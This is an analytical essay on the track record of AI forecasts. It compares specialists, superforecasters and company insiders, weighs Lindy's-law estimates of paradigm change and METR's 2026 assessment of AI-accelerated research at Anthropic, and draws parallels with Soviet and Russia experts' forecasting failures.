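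On the climate questions, by contrast, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

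Specialists in AI and in climate technology expected more progress in their fields than the generalists did, which made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate. Their optimism could come from having a stake in the field, or from having chosen the field because they believed in it. Either way, the AI specialists' better results do not prove that they had better judgment, because the same optimism would have made their forecasts less accurate if language models had stalled.

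Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Neither specialists nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a rule that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and such questions favour simple rules.

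Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither group's views much. Accuracy could not settle the dispute either, because the participants who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view about long-term dangers.

Forecasters with little stake in AI have made the same mistake elsewhere. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) examines AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto reports that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation and in the number of relevant publications. General optimism or pessimism about AI does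 not easily explain why they overestimated these inputs but underestimated the results.

### The monthly panel

The Institute's newer project asks the same people new questions every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

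Company staff and policy specialists have different things to lose, yet they gave similar answers, which is some of the best evidence against the claim that people's stakes affect their forecasts. The comparison is rough, because "industry" covers people with very different amounts of money in AI, and Murphy and colleagues grouped people by expertise, not by shareholdings.

Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved too slow. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. OpenAI published its solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year after the experts answered. At a constant yearly rate, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 on a stricter Metaculus question,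 *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark had only 15 problems at the time, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a reader's comment under the report, the best earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was much too low, but solving two more problems is a less dramatic advance than reaching a 2030 score within weeks suggests.

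The most recent example is a survey from April and May 2026, in which panellists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

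All three groups expected AI to approach those levels later than it did, although most of the public has no career in AI to protect. A shared habit, such as expecting progress to slow down, explains the error better than a stake does.

Over nine months, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century, experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts updated more slowly, as we would expect if professionals cling to their past statements. But the superforecasters also started lower, which could explain their larger increase.

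In 2025 the experts gave an average chance of 28% to a stall, in which AI would stay close to its current abilities until 2030, and 23% to rapid progress. However, the question asked panellists to predict which of three scenarios the average panellist would pick in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out that this differs from a direct forecast, as a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

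### Company leaders, company staff and academics

The people with the most at stake predicted the fastest progress. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the leaders of the main AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. After that deadline, he said that this was true at Anthropic and some of its partners, then added that it held for many teams but not everywhere.

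Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts in a similar way. Still, the forecast was more premature than foolish. In October 2026 Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. The essay's other example is Elon Musk, who has predicted about seven times that Tesla's cars would be close to fully autonomous within about a year. A critic chose both examples, so they don't show how often company leaders are wrong, but they fit the expectation that people raising money will overstate the pace of progress.

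The same essay cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. The AAAI asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Of the surveys, this one counts most directly against the idea that insiders cannot imagine the current approach failing.

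One reader of the essay thought that "unlikely" leaves room for a chance above 10%, and another replied that people attach very different numbers to the word. The survey has a second weakness as evidence about stakes, because about two-thirds of its 475 respondents worked in universities, where many researchers would benefit if scaling turned out not to be enough. It does show that most of the field has not made the Sovietologists' mistake of ignoring the possibility that the existing system could fail. But respondents who doubt that scaling will reach the final goal may not expect it to stall or give way suddenly.

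One study allows a closer comparison of researchers with different employers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would come to do AI research itself. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profit organisations.

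Most of the company staff saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained and would take new ideas to overcome. Interviewees explained this split in ways that favoured one side or the other. Company staff said they had watched from the inside as earlier objections failed one after another. Sceptics said companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. One interviewee recalled that academics could not discuss the subject for fear of losing funding, and another said anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

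The four former employees are the most interesting group because they had seen the inside of a company but no longer worked for one. Their views were mixed. If inside knowledge alone made current staff confident, former staff should be confident too, so their mixed views are weak evidence that employment matters. But four people is a very small sample, some of them probably still own shares, and they may have left because they had doubts.

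The sample as a whole has similar problems. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. An AI model sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. The interviews help explain why people disagree, but they do not outweigh the panel's much larger sample, in which the professions barely differed. The two results could both be right if people at a few leading companies hold unusual views about automated research that do not show up in a broad category called "industry".

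### What a proper test would need

None of these studies separates the effect of having a stake from the effect of inside knowledge. People at AI companies have both shares and access to unpublished results, while most superforecasters have neither. If one group forecasts better, we can't tell which difference explains it. If they do equally well, the advantage of knowledge may have cancelled out the harm of a stake. A proper test would ask the same questions of people with both a stake and inside knowledge, people with only a stake, people with only inside knowledge, and people with neither.

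| | Large stake | Little or no stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside knowledge** | Current company researchers with shares | Former researchers who have sold their shares |
| **Public knowledge only** | Investors in AI companies | Superforecasters |

Comparing people in the same row would isolate the effect of having a stake, and comparing those in the same column would isolate the effect of knowledge. Researchers would have to measure stake and knowledge directly. To measure stake, they could ask what share of a person's wealth depends on AI companies, how much of their published work uses the current approach, and what they have predicted in public. They could measure knowledge by access to internal results or by a score on a technical test.

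Even within a row, people differ in other ways. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future rest largely on beliefs about how technology develops through history, which technical knowledge does not settle. Someone who believes that progress always accelerates may buy shares for that reason. The best remedy is to compare the same people's forecasts before and after they leave a company or sell their shares. The Institute could do this with its monthly panel if it asked members about their holdings.

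The questions should cover stalls, replacements and accelerations separately, because a stake may push each forecast in a different direction and the errors would cancel in an average. Forecasters should also answer questions about a field in which they have no stake, to show who is optimistic in general. AI researchers, for example, could forecast the price of hydrogen. If half the forecasters, chosen at random, answered anonymously and half under their own names, the difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how much people adjust their forecasts for an audience.

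The hardest requirement to meet is having enough sudden changes. Suppose that each possible change has a 20% chance of happening, that neutral forecasters say 20%, and that forecasters with a stake say 10%. Their average Brier scores will be 0.16 and 0.17, so the neutral group leads by an average of 0.01 per question. On a single question, it leads by 0.17 if the change happens and trails by 0.03 if it does not, so the standard deviation is 0.08. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*. For the average lead to be twice the standard deviation, √*n* must be 16, so the test needs 256 questions, and about 51 of the changes would have to happen.

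A bigger bias would be easier to detect. If the forecasters with a stake said 2% instead of 10%, about 80 questions would be enough, but 16 changes would still have to happen. AI has had about five changes of approach in seventy years, and the tournament's four AI results were so closely related that they were nearly a single event. Researchers could add other technologies, but AI Impacts found only ten events that clearly produced a hundred-year jump, and nobody had collected probabilities beforehand from people with and without a stake.

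The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

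## Whether and how suddenly today's AI methods will be superseded

Most AI researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will produce human-level AI. Those doubts matter less to a forecaster if a better method would arrive soon and continue from where today's models stopped. Some critics have said specifically what language models cannot do, so we can test their claims against the systems of late 2026.

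### The limits that critics name

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. The largest language models at the time were trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, roughly fifty times less. The comparison is crude, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive and people who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence.

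LeCun's new company, AMI, is building "world models". Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end. A world model predicts how a situation will change, so that a machine can try out a plan before acting. LeCun's version, JEPA, summarizes the visible part of a video and uses that to predict a summary of the missing part. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

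Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion, but reports that recent preprints from LeCun's circle found current world models still brittle. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of his talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026, says he still argued that AI cannot master the physical world through language alone. AI's recent successes in mathematics and programming don't test that claim, because neither requires a machine to handle objects.

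They do test another of his arguments. The argument assumes that each token a model writes has a small chance, *e*, of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But Genewein and colleagues list a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A system that could not notice and repair its own mistakes could hardly have done that, so the assumption that errors are permanent is wrong.

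Marcus's objection dates from the 1990s, when he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have worked out the rule, and Marcus concluded that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as learned weights. In 2025 he found support in an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed at large versions of simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves with ten discs. Critics replied that the models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution.

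Both sides can cite the mathematical results of 2026 as evidence. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker is the kind of program Marcus has in mind, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules. But the neural network that writes the proofs is still a language model that has learned to use a checker. Whether Marcus was right therefore depends on whether the tools count as part of the method.

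Ilya Sutskever helped to build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, so he has less reason than most critics to dislike scaling. In a November 2025 interview he said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He argued that models generalise much worse than people. A model that excels in programming contests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours and beats a more gifted one who has practised for 100. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

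Better test scores cannot settle this, because a model that scores very well after far more practice than any person gets could still be a slow learner. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025, but he would not describe his ideas for solving the problem, so outsiders can judge them only by his record and his interests.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts that language models will ever carry out long, ambitious projects on their own, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. Some people have done this, so he infers that a suitable learning algorithm exists, and he looks for it in the human cortex. Unlike LeCun and Sutskever, he is not trying to build an alternative to language models, and he hopes nobody builds one until someone knows how to make it safe.

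One objection to Byrnes's example is that hardly any people could pass it either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a more modest test at Epoch AI. Researchers there gave six AI models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet replace them. In the same month, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty level. Byrnes's limit still holds, but it may not hold for long.

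Critics have also named limits that AI later overcame. Computer security researcher Carlini (2025) admits in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that around 2021 he thought a model trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a task that would prove them wrong. The hardest task on his own list was producing new knowledge, which AI has since done in mathematics.

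Carlini still expects something to stop the growth, though he has no idea what. The cause need not be technical. NASA's share of the American budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within five, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Carlini thought it possible that AI would beat humans within three to five years, and also possible that it would plateau. He held these views a week before he joined Anthropic, and working there might make a plateau harder to imagine.

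### How soon a comparable change might come

Sceptics often argue that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new method. Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, answered them on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepted for the sake of argument that a new method was necessary and asked how long one usually takes to arrive.

He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose an approach is *a* years old and will last *T* years in total, and that today is equally likely to be any moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The approach survives at least *t* more years only if that fraction is no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so the chance that something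 comparable replaces it within *t* years is

*t*/(*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. With *a* = 9, the chance that it will be superseded is 25% within three years, about 36% within five and 50% within nine. Alexander points out that three to five years is about how long many believers in language models expect human-level AI to take, so needing a new method is no reason to stop worrying.

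The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. The table applies the formula to five of the landmarks that Alexander lists.

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | Chance of a comparable change within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 24% |
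| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 8% |

These figures can all be right, because small changes come more often than large ones. But to choose a row, a forecaster must already know how much of the current approach must be replaced. LeCun would keep deep learning but drop the language model, which points to the third row. Byrnes wants a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, which points to the fourth or fifth.

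The list may be misleading. It has three entries since 2017 but none between 1967 and 2010, even though backpropagation became widely known in 1986. Recent steps are easier to remember, and some may look minor in twenty years. Shortening the list makes landmarks look rarer.

Alexander's conclusion also depends on getting the particular advance that human-level AI needs, but the formula gives only the chance of some advance as important as the transformer. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the chance of getting the right one in the next five years falls from 36% to about 18%, ignoring the possibility of two advances.

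Growth in research makes a comparable change more likely. If we measure an approach's age in research effort instead of years, and effort grows by 20% a year, the next five years would contain almost twice as much research as the last nine. The chance of a comparable change in those five years would then rise from 36% to 65%. Alexander thinks discoveries usually get harder at about the rate that fields grow, which would cancel out this increase. But he considers AI's growth exceptional, so he expects a new method sooner than the formula implies.

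The formula is most useful for keeping forecasters from saying "never". When Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the Soviet Union was 62 years old, and the formula gives a 10% chance that it would dissolve by the end of 1991. Nobody should have based policy on that number, but it is a better forecast than the agencies' estimate that year, which ruled out a threat to the regime for the foreseeable future.

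### Whether a new method would start where the old one stopped

Alexander thinks a change of method might barely show in the trend. He argues that the leading laboratories will not risk pursuing anything else as long as more computation keeps improving language models. If it stops doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then progress from the same point at the same rate. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, but the data centres for the next method already exist.

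This assumes that the next method will run well on the same chips. It is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of the date. If laboratories ignore alternatives while scaling works, the new method has to come from people like LeCun and Sutskever, who have much less computation, so an estimate based on the past rate of discovery may be too early.

The transformer's history supports his view that progress is smooth. Its central mechanism, attention, had already improved machine translation in 2014. Earlier networks also followed scaling laws, and the best language-modelling loss shows no obvious jump in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, though its slope may have changed. Small improvements can also add up to a large one. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, programmers cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations.

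Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that once a brain-like method does anything impressive that language models cannot, it will need at most thirty person-years of further work to far surpass people at almost everything. A team of thirty could do that work in a year. He also expects the method to need surprisingly little computation.

He bases this on biology. The instructions for building a human brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that the core of intelligence is fairly simple, and that language models lack it and make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and research. Until the new method was complete, language models would outperform it at everything, so hardly anyone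 would notice it.

His critics reply that inventors nearly always build a poor version of something first. The first brain-like systems would probably waste computation and need a large data centre to do anything useful. Engineers could also combine them with language models or train them partly on human writing, and either way the new method would join the existing trend gradually. One critic expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster of chips more than a year before superintelligence could be trained on a single gaming chip.

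Byrnes thinks that combining the way people learn with the way language models learn would make the human way worse. A language model that sees a statement often enough in training tends to repeat it, whereas a person who hears the same statement may decide that the speaker is wrong.

Each side can find support in the game of Go. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing itself, climbed from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best in about 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole improved steadily over many years, from amateur to champion level, and programs before AlphaGo Zero that imitated human players had already come close to the top.

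The critics' appeal to evolution is also less decisive than it looks. They argue that a partly copied brain should be useful because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. But inventors also improved the steam engine gradually, and engineers who copied a modern engine one part at a time might still find that nothing moved until they fitted the last part.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits. AI's past changes also support his critics, since even AlexNet was only about three years ahead of the trend. His scenario should therefore be given a low probability, but a steady trend in language models is no evidence against it. Any warning would come from a small system that learned unusually fast from very little data.

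Unlike Alexander and Byrnes, Genewein and colleagues hold that nobody can say much about what would follow a true paradigm shift. They expect one to come when researchers have exhausted the improvements to current methods. It might make AI far more efficient with data or energy, perhaps through chips that imitate nerve cells, or remove mathematical limits on what today's networks can compute. Forecasters cannot extend a trend past such a shift, because the relation between computation and ability would be new. Genewein and colleagues recommend studying the limits that would apply to any intelligent system.

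They then spend most of their discussion on improvements to the current approach, which they consider easier to predict. This is sensible, but choices like it leave a field knowing much more about improvements to current methods than about what might replace them. The boundary between the two is also unclear. World models appear both in their examples of paradigm shifts and among the improvements that researchers are already working on. If LeCun succeeds, people will disagree about whether the result is a new paradigm or the next version of the old one.

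### AI that speeds up AI research

A sudden change could also come from AI itself, if it helps researchers improve the current approach or find a new one. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can contribute to its successors. It can write better code and designs, produce better training data, or divide work among specialised agents and use the savings to run more of them. Each improvement could then speed up the next. The process might instead fade out if researchers cannot check results fast enough or experiments take too long.

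A small team from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this had begun. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

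Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

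A faster rise does not prove that AI caused the acceleration. In May 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offered less dramatic explanations for Anthropic's recent gains. The company had been behind on the index and might have caught up, or it might have spent unusually heavily on one training run. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is now confident that growth in training computation does not fully explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

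Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Progress comes from both more computation and better methods, so if computation grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed.

- Let *c* be the old yearly growth from computation and *m* the growth from better methods. Doubling the total requires *c* + *km* = 2(*c* + *m*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*m*. Methods must improve 2.5 times as fast if *c* is half of *m*, and three times as fast if the two are equal.
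- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it without more experiments takes nine times as much labour.
- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further.

Cotra is unsure how much of the speed-up is due to AI, so she starts from a factor of two to three. This gives four to nine times as much labour at first and perhaps ten times now, which she notes is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report. She thinks that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

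The staff's own figure agrees with the extrapolation, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. The extrapolation also assumes that work on messy problems will speed up as much as work on tasks with clear answers.

That assumption also matters for whether today's methods will be replaced. If AI doubled the pace at which researchers found new methods, five years would count as ten in Alexander's formula, and the chance of a change comparable to the transformer would rise from 36% to 53%. But inventing a new paradigm is among the least well-specified tasks in research. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only in the way earlier software did.

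### What Anthropic and Google said about their own pace

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had clearly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

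The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

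The public wording in August was therefore not false, but readers would have learned more from "about two". Within three months, Anthropic had both a reason to report a figure below the threshold, because obligations applied above it, and a reason to report a high figure, because it was seeking investors. It is hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding the trend, though, since its chief executive had publicly named AI-built AI as his first concern in September and asked the industry to slow down. It also gave METR access, although it then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

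By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

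The two statements can both be true. By Cotra's reasoning, if AI made Google's researchers 50% more productive, better methods would arrive about 22% faster and overall progress would speed up by only 11 to 15%. A company could honestly call that speedup insignificant in a safety report while an executive honestly called AI's contribution major. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But each statement suited its audience, because an acceleration makes a safety report less reassuring and an interview about new products more impressive.

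The same reasoning helps explain how Anthropic and Google could differ so much. Because large gains in productivity turn into small gains in overall speed, a company can use AI everywhere for a long time before the trend visibly changes. But Google was assessing itself, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged as low as 1.1, so the real gap between the companies may be smaller than their conclusions suggest.

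Outsiders did not foresee the acceleration any better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Neither METR nor Greenblatt had Anthropic's reasons for understating the figure, but they had mostly seen the company's released models. Mowshowitz thinks the change becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are included. Access to unreleased models may not be enough in future, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

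## Remedies that change who makes the forecast

Many proposals for better forecasts would change who makes them. Critics of Soviet studies wanted scholars with different training, sources and colleagues, and there are similar proposals for AI forecasting. Russia specialists have since had more than thirty years to show whether such changes help.

### Proposals for repairing Soviet studies

Dallin told Abele that scholars had concentrated on the leaders in Moscow partly because the leaders were easier to study than the rest of the country. He wanted students to go to the provinces, work with Soviet institutes and survey public opinion, especially among the non-Russian peoples. He also wanted scholars trained in several disciplines, who would understand how Soviet politics depended on the economy and culture. Such fieldwork might have revealed how strong national feeling had become, but the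 Soviet government would hardly have allowed it before Gorbachev.

Sovietologists could have studied the non-Russian republics more than they did, and careers help explain why they didn't. Suny, in *Sovietology and the End of the Cold War*, recalls that scholars who didn't centre their research on Russia were at a professional disadvantage. As a historian of the Caucasus, he had to learn Armenian, Georgian and Turkish, which took time that a colleague working on Moscow could spend publishing. This career effect is more convincing than the one Pipes alleged, because it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the Soviet Union to survive. The ordinary rewards of academic life were enough to steer people away from the evidence that it might not.

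Émigrés like Birman were another neglected source. Robert Daniels pointed to a precedent in the Harvard Refugee Interview Project of the early 1950s, in which researchers systematically questioned people who had left the Soviet Union. Comparing many such accounts would have partly answered the objection that émigrés exaggerate.

According to Kennedy-Pipe, Ronald Hill proposed an alliance in which area specialists would supply data and knowledge of the region, and social scientists would supply rigorous methods for interpreting it. He doubted that newcomers who knew nothing of the Soviet past could build market democracies there.

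Daniels, who had pointed out that Sovietology was never one discipline, thought it needed less repair than this. Its scholars helped calm the hysteria about communist expansion early in the Cold War. Yet having many disciplines did not help much while they worked apart. The political scientists forecasting the regime's future, for example, mostly did not use Feshbach's figures on infant deaths.

Other reformers wanted closer ties with comparative politics, the study of how political systems differ and change. Its scholars had just developed a theory of how dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America became democracies, often through bargains between the old rulers and the opposition. In 1994 Philippe Schmitter and Terry Lynn Karl, who had worked on those cases, urged their colleagues to add the post-communist countries. Valerie Bunce, a specialist on Eastern Europe, questioned whether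 the two groups were similar enough to compare, since the post-communist countries also had to build a market economy, and mass movements and national liberation had mattered far more there.

Bunce largely won the argument. *Searching for Transitologists* (Gans-Morse, 2004) examined 131 articles on post-communist regime change, published in ten leading journals between 1991 and 2003. Half mentioned the theory, but only 22 started from it, and 15 of those altered it heavily. The other seven applied or recommended it more or less unchanged. Scholars of the region therefore hardly tried this reform.

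### Forecasting Russia after 1991

Dallin got more of what he wanted. Once Russia opened, graduate students spread across its 89 regions, and Rutland, in *Post-Sovietology Blues*, describes a "veritable tsunami" of regional research, most of it valuable. But Rutland still could not say clearly that academics had followed Russia better than they had followed the Soviet Union in its last years.

Rutland lists many events that he says nobody foresaw and few people had even discussed as possibilities. In December 1993 the party of the extreme nationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky came first in the parliamentary election with 23% of the vote. A year later Yeltsin sent tanks into Chechnya. In 1996 he went from a 3% approval rating to re-election in less than six months. The financial system crashed in August 1998, and then Yeltsin resigned in favour of the almost unknown Vladimir Putin. By Rutland's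 account, the specialists had failed Dallin's easy test again.

Part of the trouble was that academic research was slow. A doctorate takes at least five years, so a student who chose the miners' strikes of 1989 as a topic finished when it was out of date. Funding may also have influenced the new experts. The international financial institutions and government agencies that promoted Russia's economic reforms also paid generously for research on them. Two of the policies that had won Russia praise, a convertible currency and the use of treasury bonds to cover the budget deficit, then helped cause the 1998 crash. Rutland does not show that the funding changed anyone's conclusions, but the new experts had interests of their own.

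Gans-Morse's survey is less critical of the academics. Critics accused them of assuming that Russia and its neighbours were all moving towards liberal democracy. He found that scholars rarely called democracy even the probable outcome, and some were already writing about new forms of authoritarian rule. On this question they considered a wider range of outcomes than the Sovietologists had. But a forecast also needs to include how likely each outcome is. Rutland ends his review with the sensible advice to "expect the unexpected", but he doesn't attach any probabilities to it.

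### What the experts expected in Ukraine

Polls are better evidence than recollections. In the last week of February 2014, researchers at the College of William & Mary asked 905 scholars of international relations whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. Only 14% said yes. The poll closed on 27 February, and by the next day Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea.

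In Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?*, specialists on Russia, Eastern Europe or international security answered somewhat more accurately than the rest, as did scholars who belonged to none of the discipline's rival schools of thought. Those at the 25 most prestigious institutions did worst. Tenure made no difference, although its job security should have helped if career fears were discouraging unusual forecasts. However, this was one event, and some of the groups were small.

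The same project polled scholars again between December 2021 and January 2022, when more than 100,000 Russian troops stood near the border. This time 56% expected Russia to use force against Ukraine within a year, and 20% did not. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022) reported in *Poll* that 60% of specialists on the region and 58% of everyone else expected it. The 58% looks too high, since the overall figure was 56%. The counts in Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* show that 36 of 60 regional specialists said yes, which leaves 167 of the other 302, or 55%. With only 60 specialists, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

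Even these answers make the experts' foresight look better than it was, because a limited attack would also have counted as a yes. On 3 December, almost two weeks before the poll opened, the *Washington Post* had reported American intelligence about a planned offensive with 175,000 troops.

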